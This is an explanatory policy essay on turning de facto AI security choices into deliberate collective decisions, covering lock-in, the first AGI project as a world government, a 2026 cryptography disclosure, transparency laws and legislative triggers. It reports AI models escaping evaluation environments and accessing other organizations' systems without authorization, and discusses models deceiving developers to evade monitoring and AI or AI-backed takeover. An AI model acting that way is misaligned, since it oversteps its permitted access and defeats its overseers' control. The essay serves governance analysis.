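# Mechanisms for turning de facto AI security choices into deliberate collective decisions

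## How AI security choices get made without a decision

AI security, in its widest sense, concerns how a society protects itself once AI systems exist that could help someone take down a power grid, design a pathogen or seize a government. Two terms mark how far the technology might go. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do essentially all the economically useful cognitive work that people do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every cognitive task. (The US administration also says "Super Intelligence", but it uses the phrase for AI of every kind.)

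A security architecture is the arrangement by which a society prevents catastrophic use or loss of control of a powerful technology. It has to settle who may build the technology, who may use it, who monitors the builders, and whether the resulting power ends up in one place or many. For AI, much of this architecture is taking shape through the ordinary business of the frontrunners, the companies and states whose AI is at or near the most capable in the world. For example, a company picks which customers get a new model first, or an intelligence agency asks a lab to hold back a result. Each act may be sensible, and hardly any of them looks like a constitutional matter. When such acts add up to an outcome that the people affected never decided on, the outcome is a de facto choice.

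### Centralized and pluralistic security

Under centralized security, one authority or a tight coalition controls the most dangerous capabilities. For example, a few allied governments might run a guarded campus that houses the world's only superintelligent systems. A hospital in Lagos that needed a new vaccine would send its request there. The campus's operators would also monitor every large data center in the world for signs that someone was training a rival system, and their inspectors could shut a site down within an hour. Everyone's safety would depend on the people who run the campus and on their systems obeying them.

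Under pluralistic security, many independent actors hold advanced capabilities and defend against and check one another. The same hospital runs its own advanced model, bought from one of a dozen suppliers, and the model patches the hospital's software faster than attackers can find holes in it. Banks, ministries and neighboring states do the same. If one of them turns aggressive, the others can notice and contain it, but nobody can shut everyone down.

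Pieces of both already exist. According to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026), more than 100 companies signed an open letter in August 2026 warning organizations that they had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks on targets such as hospitals and water plants. The letter's remedy was pluralistic, with organizations everywhere hardening their own systems. Days later, OpenAI took a small step the other way. It said it would soon release its Astra model broadly but, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), would at first limit the model's strongest cyber capabilities to trusted testers.

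Which architecture is safer depends a good deal on the offense-defense balance, the cost of attacking with a given technology relative to the cost of defending against it. William MacAskill's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (Forethought, 2025) discusses one end of that scale, a defense-dominant world, where holding territory, resources or power is much easier and cheaper than taking it, so even weak parties can keep what they have.

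The case for a central authority depends heavily on how well defenses work, as an example with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose 100 independent actors hold a capability with which any one of them could cause a global catastrophe, and each has a 1 percent chance per year of doing so, by malice or accident. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent a year. Few people would accept a pluralistic architecture at that level of risk. If defenders stopped 999 in 1,000 attempts, however, the yearly risk would fall to about 0.1 percent, and a central authority would add very little protection while concentrating enormous power.

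Nobody yet knows which of these worlds mature AI will bring. The companies' letter suggests that attackers have the edge in computer security for now, but defenders could gain it once they have repaired their old software. The letter is also weak evidence about pathogens or drones. MacAskill notes that castles and trench warfare each favored defenders for a while, until new weapons overcame them.

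Either architecture can close off the other while people wait to see which is better. Once a developer has published a model's weights (the numbers that encode what the model has learned), nobody can recall the copies. If one authority controls the strongest systems, moving to a pluralistic arrangement requires that authority to give up its advantage voluntarily.

### How a default hardens

OpenAI's trusted testers illustrate how this could happen if the temporary arrangement lasted. The frontrunner acts first, drawing up a list for its own reasons. Others would then come to rely on that list. Testers would build products and procedures that assume access, rival developers would copy the list rather than make their own, and insurers would start asking clients whether they are on it. By then the arrangement would be hard to reverse. Opening the capability to everyone would arm attackers against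 organizations that had no chance to prepare, while closing it to everyone would take away a tool the testers depend on. The organizations on the list would also be better able to defend it, since they would earn money from the arrangement and know more about the model than the legislators who might want to change it.

Each of these steps can happen without bad intentions or even much foresight. This pattern is called path dependence, in which early steps make later alternatives harder to adopt. Most path dependence is mild, but MacAskill is concerned with a stronger kind, in which an event could easily have gone differently, its effects last for a meaningful fraction of civilization's lifetime, and those effects predictably change how good the future is.

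The extreme case is lock-in. MacAskill prefers a definition from the researchers Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. A feature of the world locks in at a given time if there was notable uncertainty before then about how it would turn out in the long run, and far fewer possibilities remain likely afterwards. The definition has no exact threshold, because "notable" and "far fewer" come in degrees. It also covers arrangements that the people in power could change at any moment but never will, which MacAskill regards as central cases.

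Nothing in history has lasted like that, because rulers die, their successors want other things, outsiders invade, and inventions upset the old order. MacAskill argues that advanced AI could remove several of these causes of change at once. A dominant power could write a constitution and train an AGI to enforce it. It could give that AGI control of the police and the army, and store copies of its weights in several places so that no single attack could destroy it. It could also periodically reload the original to check whether later versions had drifted. MacAskill compares this to summoning Madison and Hamilton whenever a court disagreed about the US Constitution.

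A ruling group does not need all of this on the first day. In what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity", a world government whose leaders can very probably hold power for 10 years uses those years to secure the next 20, then uses those 20 to secure another 40. For indefinite lock-in, the risk of losing power must also shrink from term to term. If the group has a constant 90 percent chance of surviving each term, its chance of lasting through ten doubling terms, or 10,230 years, is 0.9¹⁰, about 35 percent, and over further terms the chance goes to zero. If the risk instead starts at 10 percent and halves with every term, the chance of holding on forever is about 81 percent. MacAskill thinks better prediction, surveillance and AI enforcement would let rulers keep getting better at staying in power.

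If MacAskill is right, the point of no return may come well before anyone has the technology for permanent rule. A ten-year arrangement that everyone regards as provisional could settle the long-term outcome.

Pluralistic security carries its own lock-in risk, because it may preserve many centers of power while freezing their relative sizes. In a strongly defense-dominant world, rivals cannot take things from one another, so the initial distribution of power could persist indefinitely. One reader, replying to MacAskill's summary of Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, objected that several entrenched institutions with conflicting values would keep competing, and that something like natural selection would keep the future changing. That objection has force where rivals can still take things from one another.

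### The first AGI project as a de facto world government

*Thoughts on AGI and world government* (MacAskill and Hadshar, 2026) argues that, in the extreme case of centralization, the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone having planned it.

MacAskill and Hadshar argue that if the project's engineers can align an AGI, meaning make it reliably pursue the goals they intend, somebody has to choose those goals. The obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the last word, including where the AGI's written instructions are unclear. The board then controls the AGI and, through it, the systems the AGI goes on to build. An intelligence explosion follows, in which AI speeds up AI research so much that capabilities rise very fast. If the explosion is large enough, AGI soon gives way to superintelligence, and the project gains what they call a decisive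 strategic advantage, a lead sufficient for complete world domination. The project might automate more than 99 percent of the economy, disarm other militaries without bloodshed, or sabotage every competing project. The board could also hand power back, by publishing the model or giving it to elected leaders, but the board would decide whether to do so.

The argument needs three premises: alignment works, the jump in capability is large, and nobody checks the project in time.

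Alignment matters least to whether people get to decide. If it fails, the project does not become a world government, but misaligned AI probably takes control instead, and people don't get to decide in that case either.

The premise about checks is weaker than it looks when applied to a private company. MacAskill and Hadshar think a company is the least likely founder of a world government, because its own government starts with far more hard power, can monitor the company's work, and can take over. A takeover would only move the advantage from the company to the state. Other countries could still threaten war, or withhold parts essential for making chips, until the leading state shared the model's weights. A coalition of states would be harder to pressure, since it could contain the whole chip supply chain and leave fewer adversaries outside. All of these checks take time, and the time available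 depends on the jump.

The size and speed of the jump in capability matter most. Without a large jump, competitors catch up and the world looks much as it does now. Capability can be treated, crudely, as a single number. If it doubles every six months, a developer with a three-month lead is about 1.4 times as capable as its nearest rival. If AI research accelerates until capability doubles every week, the same three-month lead amounts to 13 doublings, or a factor of about 8,000.

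It is uncertain whether anything like this will happen. In the Forethought summary, MacAskill put the chance of an intelligence explosion starting within ten years at over 1 in 3. MacAskill and Hadshar describe their note as work in progress and claim only that the evidence cannot rule out an explosion that is very fast, very sustained and very concentrated. They tentatively argue that taking the scenario seriously strengthens the case for a coalition of democracies to run the first project under explicitly temporary rules, like those that once governed the satellite consortium Intelsat. They do not argue that such a project would be desirable all things considered.

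Two comments on the note argue for pluralism. Ebenezer Dukakis would rather design global governance to survive as many simultaneous failures as possible, especially correlated ones, than perfect a single institution that everything depends on. The other commenter, damc4, doubts that democratic government would control the project, because no democracy has ever faced a situation in which officials could seize so much power so quickly. That doubt is hard to rebut with historical evidence. But neither commenter disputes the jump, and if it does come, anyone who wants power spread among many holders would have to arrange that beforehand.

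### The cryptography disclosures of December 2026

A smaller case, with real dates, shows the same drift into a choice. Cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private and proves who sent it, protects bank logins, medical records and military networks. In July 2026 Anthropic was still publishing what its models found in cryptography. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes an attack that significantly weakens HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a new way to attack a cut-down version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither result affected systems in use.

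The companies handled later findings differently. VandeHei (2026) reports in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that since the summer, Anthropic, OpenAI and to a lesser extent Google had been telling two US government bodies that their models were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics relevant to breaking encryption. The two bodies were the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and helps protect the government's own, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The talks stayed secret for months.

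The government asked the labs to stop, but VandeHei could not establish whether all of them did. *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story published by Geo News, reports that all three paused at the NSA's request, with Anthropic on hold since October and Google's cryptography research stopped since November.

The public found out on December 2, when the NSA and two other US cybersecurity offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use. Nobody named the affected algorithms. The offices said the discoveries posed no "immediate and widespread threat", an assessment they had reached in consultation with the companies. The NSA separately urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which relies on different mathematics.

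Three days later, Anthropic (2026) confirmed in a joint statement with OpenAI that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The companies had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. They also moved up the migration of their own systems, which had been several years away, to the first half of 2027.

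A few people outside the talks learned more. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the chief executive of Cloudflare, which carries a large share of web traffic, saying the company had been briefed. British officials confirmed that the discovery was real. Everyone else had to guess, and Caputo, Pantazi and Kay (2026), in *The world is not ending*, describe a week of mixed messages in which bitcoin plunged and even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge how severe the threat was.

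There is a serious case for keeping such matters within a small group. A published attack helps criminals and foreign intelligence services before hospitals and banks have replaced their vulnerable systems. VandeHei likens the NSA's scrutiny of unreleased models to "a secret regulatory regime" and reports that the administration has rejected or pulled back several of them, but still calls the handling smart and proactive. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the government should decide "who sees what when" where encryption is concerned. They may well be right about the outcome, since a de facto choice can still be a good one.

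The cybersecurity researcher Christopher Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, is more troubled by the near absence of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which is responsible for the civilian cryptography standards. NIST put out one short statement that named no algorithms, while the most useful technical information came from the NSA, an agency that many cryptographers distrust. Soghoian thinks people outside the intelligence agencies should have a part in any decision to keep such a flaw secret, because the whole economy bears the cost of a rushed repair.

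The arrangement also seems to be becoming more formal. Geo News reported that the NSA is considering rules that would require security clearances for sensitive cryptography work in the AI industry and give the agency a first look at any significant code-breaking result. The NSA would then be entitled to consultation that began as a private habit. One of the story's anonymous sources said that some non-American cryptographers could lose access to their own work.

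### What would count as a decision

A deliberate collective decision has to meet three conditions. The choice must be open, meaning that more than one option is still feasible and the people deciding know they are choosing. Those affected must be represented, in person or by someone who answers to them. The outcome must be binding, so that a frontrunner who dislikes it cannot carry on as before. A decision point is a moment when a body with the authority to enforce such a decision can make it.

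The cryptography affair did well on the first of these conditions, because when the private talks began, the labs and the government could still have published, briefed a wider group or kept quiet. It fell short on representation. An elected administration represents Americans to some extent, but people in every country rely on the same algorithms, and even Americans could not press their government on talks they did not know about. The outcome was not clearly binding either. The pause rested on a request, and Reuters could not determine whether the proposed rules would be formal requirements or which agency would enforce them.

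A decision point could have been created without publishing the attack. In the summer, once the labs had reported their progress, a standing board could have met in private. Its members might have included the NSA and NIST, operators of bank and hospital networks, allied governments and a few independent cryptographers under a duty of secrecy. The board would have decided who should know at once, what should stay secret and until what date, and who could keep looking for further weaknesses. Its ruling would have bound the agencies as well as the companies. The drawback is that more members would have made a leak more likely.

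The United States has a rough precedent for such a board, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, through which the government decides whether to tell the public about security flaws it finds. Soghoian considers that process biased toward secrecy and doubts that it covers attacks on the mathematics of cryptography. It also deals with flaws that the government discovers, whereas here the companies found them first.

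Even a well-designed board is useless if it meets too late. The time test compares how long a mechanism needs with how long the choice stays open:

notice + convening + deciding + enforcing < window

Notice is the time it takes for the people who would decide to learn that there is a choice. Convening brings them together with the authority to act, deciding lasts until they settle on an outcome, and enforcing lasts until the frontrunners' conduct changes. The window closes when the default has become hard to reverse. It is harder to say when the window opens, since people have to guess if they decide early but lose the alternatives if they wait too long.

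In the cryptography case, the time for an orderly repair runs out when an adversary finds the same weaknesses. A source in the Geo News story cited estimates that China's models were only 90 days behind American ones, and said the pause had already set Anthropic back nearly two months. The 90 days describe AI models in general, so they are a poor guide to when a particular weakness will be found elsewhere. Even if the private talks began on the last day of summer, 71 days passed before the public warning of December 2. With 90 days as a rough limit, a wider body that learned of the problem only then would have had 19 days to convene, decide and enforce. The real figure could be larger, or the time could already have run out, and outsiders cannot tell which while the companies withhold the discovery dates.

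## Transparency requirements that reveal a choice before it is made

In the cryptography case, notice alone took at least 71 days. A transparency requirement can shorten that part of the time test by making a frontrunner tell an outsider what it has done or is about to do. How much this helps depends on what the frontrunner must report, to whom, and most of all how early.

### What outsiders need to learn, and when

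In a hypothetical case, a company's executives approve a very large training run on January 10. Training starts on February 1 and ends on May 1, and from then on the company's researchers use the new model to help design its successor. Fifty selected customers get access on August 1, and everyone else can buy access from September 1.

People who want a say in whether the model should exist would need to know in January how much computing power the company plans to use, what abilities it expects, and which safeguards it will have ready when training ends. People who care more about whether an AI should work on its own successor could wait until April, but not until August, because by then the model would already have been doing that work for three months.

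The share of AI research done by AI deserves a separate report, since a rapid rise in it would be an early sign of an intelligence explosion. This share is hard to measure because lines of code, though easy to count, don't distinguish a company where AI writes nearly all the code and people choose every experiment from one where AI also chooses the experiments. A useful report would estimate how much longer the same research would take without AI and list the decisions that still need a person.

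Outsiders also need to hear about incidents and who has access. Access can be political even when it looks commercial. In June 2026 the European Commission confirmed that it had agreed with Anthropic on access to the company's Mythos model. According to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*, the EU had needed US permission.

A report made before an act leaves time to change it, while one made afterwards can only help people repair the damage, punish someone or choose differently next time. Incident reports always come after the incident, though a report that a model has broken out of a test environment may give early warning of something worse. Some reports are due on the day of the act, when the company has already chosen and nobody else has had time to object.

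### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), in force since January 2026, applies to anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting later fine-tuning. Its duties are heaviest for "large" developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million.

Each large developer must publish a framework explaining how it tests for catastrophic risk and how it responds to the results. The statute defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime carried out without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading control. A developer that materially changes its framework has 30 days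 to publish the new version and its reasons for the change, so the public may not learn that a commitment was weakened until a month afterward.

The developer must also publish a transparency report on each new model, summarizing its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part. The report is due no later than deployment, which means giving a third party access to the model for use. For the invented company, nothing is due in January, and the report is due by August 1 unless the fifty customers are there mainly to evaluate the model.

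The statute also requires large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries are exempt from public records requests, and only officials who need to know may read them. The statute does not require developers to report what share of their research is done by AI.

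The developer must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, it must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is narrow. Theft of a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. A model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring can count even if no one is hurt, but only if this happens outside a test designed to elicit it and shows materially greater catastrophic risk.

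Real incidents may not meet those criteria. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) mentions four cases that Anthropic reported in which Claude models reached the internet from evaluation environments and accessed other organizations' systems without authorization. SB 53 probably did not require a report if nobody was hurt and the models did not deceive Anthropic.

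The public sees the frameworks and transparency reports, with redactions that the developer must justify. From 2027 it will also get an annual summary of incidents with the names removed. The Office of Emergency Services and the state's attorney general may pass incident reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government. The attorney general can also sue a large developer for failing to report, making misleading statements or breaking its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a developer just above the $500 million line, and the statute gives nobody the power to delay a model.

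The act gives way to any federal law that preempts it, and it does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. A secrecy clause in a contract with an intelligence agency might therefore override a duty to publish.

### New York's RAISE Act

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a client note from the law firm Wiley, describes the final version as closer to California's law than the first draft was, but with only 72 hours to disclose an incident.

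Under New York's RAISE Act, developers will send their safety reports to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which supervises the state's banks and insurers, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The original bill would instead have let the public see a redacted safety protocol and the attorney general read the full one. The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new office and the attorney general will share enforcement. Private citizens cannot sue under the act.

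An incident report needs little more than a date, a short description and the reasons the event qualifies. According to the insurance publisher IRMI, it must also state whether the incident involved internal use of a model. Officials could therefore learn about a system that no customer has seen. The office can also make rules, which may matter more than the shorter deadline because officials could fill in details as the technology changes without waiting for the legislature.

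### The EU's duties and Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act requires the earliest notice. Under Article 52, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will cross 10²⁵ operations of training compute. Companies budget their computing power in advance, so the notice can arrive before training starts. The Commission then learns that a very large model is coming, but the company need not reveal what it plans to do with the model.

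Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the most advanced models to evaluate them, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. A voluntary Code of Practice describes how they can comply. Developers who sign it face a lighter administrative burden than those who prove compliance some other way, according to CSET, a research center at Georgetown University.

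Signatories to the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice must send the Commission's AI Office a Model Report before they place a model on the market. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the report covers the model's characteristics, its systemic risks and the company's response to them. A company does not have to send a report for a model it uses only internally.

The deadlines for reporting incidents depend on severity. BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and up to 15 for other cases. A reasonable suspicion that the model caused the disruption is enough to require a report. The Code also treats the theft of model weights as a serious incident in itself, according to AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*,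 whereas California does so only if the theft leads to an injury.

Outsiders see much less than the AI Office does. The Code asks companies to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where assessing or reducing systemic risk requires it. The Commission can do more with a report than any California official can. It can demand documents, run its own evaluations, impose fines, and require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Under the timetable in AI Data & Analytics Network's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the duties began on August 2, 2025, and the AI Office can enforce them from August 2026 for new models and from August 2027 for older ones.

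### Federal review under rules the public cannot read

The US federal government has relied on voluntary access to AI models. In May 2026 Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine new models before release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had made similar but more limited arrangements under President Biden. The reviews could influence how and when a model reached the public, but officials were not blocking releases.

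On June 2 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It directed several agencies to develop classified benchmarks of how well AI models can carry out cyber operations. The director of the NSA decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, whom the developer and the government choose together. The order expressly does not authorize mandatory licensing.

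Thirty days' warning before the first outside release reveals the choice before it is made, but only to a few agencies. The public could not even read the rules. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, reported that officials finished the framework by the August 1 deadline but kept it private, although only the benchmarks and thresholds were classified. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The framework was still unpublished on October 13, when Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, asked which models it covered and whether it prevented companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

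A leaked exemption makes the secrecy harder to defend. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three anonymous sources who said the framework would not apply to models with published weights. Those models were less capable than the best American ones, so the exemption may be reasonable for now. But publishing weights is the only form of release that nobody can reverse, and a debate about the exemption would have been useful before the rule existed.

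On September 9 a coalition of 28 groups wrote to the president asking for the framework's release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led the list, which ran from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right. The groups accepted that some parts might need to stay confidential, but argued that people should be able to see how the process works because the government would get the first look at very powerful technology and the power to restrict everyone else's access. They added that Congress needed the framework while drafting its own rules, and that sharing it only with the largest companies could entrench them. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, likewise reported that the preview had largely left out open-source developers.

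The charge of favoring incumbents is somewhat weaker if open models are exempt from the review. It still holds for a small company building a closed model, which would have to guess the threshold its rivals had discussed with the government. The review may also be less voluntary than the order suggests. VandeHei reported that the administration had rejected or pulled back several unreleased models, which would make the review close to a license.

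### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, and with OpenAI's president. Microsoft, which had joined the May agreements, did not sign.

The accord asks for four layers of control at companies that train and deploy frontier models. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment, an internal team checks that those controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the other three layers and makes sure that problems get fixed.

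*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the pact "morally binding". The pact contains no penalty and creates no new regulatory requirement, though its text allows that laws might follow. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start".

The accord had no dates for two months, until the White House announced some on December 3. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting technical controls in place by December 31, 2026. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by January 31, 2027, and the companies will "aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan,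 2026) notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

The accord also leaves unclear who may audit. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that it does not define an auditor's qualifications or independence, so two companies could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. For example, the firm that designed a company's controls might also certify them. Desai runs a company that sells AI assessments and would profit from stricter rules, but the accord does leave these requirements undefined.

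A more basic limitation of the accord as a source of notice is that its reports go to the company's own board. An auditor who finds something alarming has no duty under the accord to tell the government, and the public might never hear of it.

### Insiders as a source of notice

Employees usually know about safety problems first. Basu mentions a New York Times report that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If those warnings had reached a regulator, it would have learned of the risk before the hacking began, which is rare with incident reports.

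On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a alleged "breach of trust". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation found that the three had broken its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its interests before safety. Korbak said the company objected to the manner of communication with METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, even though talking to METR was the job. The three wrote in a letter that they feared the company's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

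Outsiders cannot tell who is right without knowing what information was shared. A company can have good reasons to punish a leak, since details of an unreleased model's weaknesses could help an attacker. But whether or not the punishment was justified, colleagues may become more careful about what they tell outside evaluators.

SB 53 protects "covered employees", those whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial catastrophic danger, or a violation of the act, to the attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with authority to investigate. If an employee sues and shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway for legitimate reasons. Large developers must also run an anonymous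 internal reporting channel and share the reports with their directors every quarter.

The statute's list of protected recipients does not include outside evaluators such as METR. Yet the statute also requires a large developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risk, so it depends on conversations that its whistleblower section does not clearly protect. Other labor laws might apply, and the OpenAI dispute may depend on facts that no statute addresses. But adding accredited evaluators to the list, with a duty of confidentiality, would be a modest fix.

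### Whether disclosure leads to a decision

Transparency works only if someone reads the report, understands it, has the authority to respond, and responds in time. If each step had an independent 70 percent chance of happening, a figure invented for illustration, all four would happen about 24 percent of the time. Ensuring that someone reads the report would raise that to 34 percent. If nobody has the authority to respond, the chance is zero however good the report is.

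The few cases from 2026 offer mixed evidence. The accord's clause about models accessing systems in unintended ways followed disclosures of such incidents by OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, which probably helped produce it. But the response was slow and voluntary. Meta disclosed its incident in early August, and the minimum standards are not due until about 180 days later. A UN panel has also written a brief on an incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face, so disclosure can at least start a discussion.

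The secret review framework is a less encouraging case. The public knew it existed because the executive order had openly called for it and the White House had announced that it was finished. A broad coalition asked to see the contents, but the White House had still not published them more than a month later. By contrast, when the labs privately told the NSA about their cryptographic discoveries, at least some labs paused at its request. This disclosure led to action because the NSA had leverage, although the people affected had no part in the decision.

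Companies and governments worry, with some reason, that reports leak secrets. A list of what a model can do to a power grid could help an attacker, and a developer who knew the exact test for a "covered" model could train one to score just below it. However, reports can disclose more to some readers than to others. Under SB 53, a developer may redact a public document for reasons such as trade secrets or national security, but must describe the kind of material removed and keep the original for five years. Because the developer decides what to redact, officials would need to check some of the originals for this to be much of a safeguard.

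Reports may also go unread or mean little to their readers. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's proposal for a federal framework, warns that comparable transparency reports and third-party audits depend on methods that do not yet exist. If two companies measure biological risk differently, an official cannot tell whose model is more dangerous. That is a good reason to start with facts that need little interpretation, such as the size of a planned training run, the date internal use begins and the number of organizations with access, and better risk measurements could be added later.

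The objection about power is harder to answer. California's emergency office can read an alarming summary but has no authority under SB 53 to stop what it describes. Bills in Congress would let the government block a dangerous model, but none is law. Supporters of disclosure can reply that a published report reaches people the statute doesn't mention, such as insurers, investors and voters, and gives legislators a reason to create the missing power. Publishing a framework also lets the attorney general enforce the promises in it. But these replies depend on publication, and the reports on internal use are confidential.

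### How long notice takes

| Duty | Who gets notice | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, very large models | European Commission | Within 2 weeks of knowing a model will cross the threshold |
| EU Code, Model Report | AI Office | Before the model goes on the market |
| EU Code, serious incidents | Commission and national authorities | 2 to 15 days, by severity |
| SB 53, transparency report | Public | By the moment of deployment |
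| SB 53, internal-use summaries | Office of Emergency Services | Every 3 months, or on the developer's own reasonable schedule |
| SB 53, incidents | Office of Emergency Services, or another authority in an emergency | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| RAISE Act, incidents (from January 2027) | New York Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Executive Order 14409 | Federal agencies | Up to 30 days before release to trusted partners, if the developer volunteers |
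| White House Accord | Company's own board | No deadline for audit results |

The European Commission could know about the invented company's model by January 24, if the company intends to sell it in Europe. Federal agencies might get access on July 2. California's emergency office might not receive its first summary of risks from internal use until around August 1. The public could read a transparency report on August 1, 203 days after the executives made their choice.

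A three-month delay in reporting may be tolerable while AI improves at its present pace. But if capability doubled every week, a quarterly report could arrive 13 doublings after the internal use it described began. A reporting requirement tied to the start of that use, such as a report due one week before a new model starts doing AI research, would give notice in time at either pace.

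## Legislative triggers and the power to block a model

Congress could give the officials who receive such reports the power to stop a model, but passing a bill often takes many months. Legislators can avoid this delay with a trigger, a condition they agree on in advance. Once the condition is met, a duty or power takes effect, or a meeting begins, without another vote. Under the time test, legislators have already convened and made much of the decision by then.

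### The four parts of a trigger

A trigger needs a measurable condition, a body that determines whether the condition holds, a consequence, and a way to lift the consequence. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan included all four in the July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). Trahan has since revised the bill.

The bill's main trigger is for emergency orders, which require an "imminent catastrophic risk". This means a present or impending risk of a catastrophe, which the bill defines much as California's SB 53 does.

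The largest developers must each hire an independent verification organization (IVO), a federally licensed private evaluator that can access unredacted records at any time. If an IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it has 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who decides whether to act.

The Secretary may suspend or restrict a model's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order requires only a preliminary determination and expires after 45 days, while a final order requires a written finding and expires after 90 days. The penalty for defying an order is up to $10 million per violation per day, or up to $450 million for a single violation that lasts the full term of a provisional order. Willful violations are crimes.

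Every order must state what would end it, and the Secretary must rescind it once the developer has met those conditions or the risk has passed. The developer can also demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to the federal courts in Washington. If a final order directly follows a provisional one, the two can last at most 135 days in total before the Secretary must make a new finding. These limits keep an emergency measure from becoming permanent. But if the danger doesn't go away, officials must make their case again every 90 days against a company that may have far more engineers and lawyers.

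### How the condition can go wrong

A legislative trigger can be met too early, when there is no danger, or too late, after the damage has happened. A developer may also be able to keep it from ever being met. Which of these failures is most likely depends on whether the trigger is a compute threshold, a capability test, an incident or an expert finding.

Compute is the easiest trigger to measure. Under the July bill, anyone who trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations must publish a transparency report on it and report critical safety incidents. Unlike the other three triggers, a compute threshold can take effect before the model exists, as the EU's does. It will cover some harmless models, which is a minor problem if the only consequence is paperwork but a serious one if the models are banned.

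The more serious problem with compute thresholds is that they go out of date. Suppose the compute needed to reach a given level of ability halves each year. A model that takes 4 × 10²⁶ operations today would take 10²⁶ in two years and half that in three, and the rule would then no longer cover an equally dangerous model. The July bill lets officials raise its thresholds by regulation but not lower them. It does count later substantial modifications toward the total, which prevents a developer from stopping training just below the threshold and continuing it under another name.

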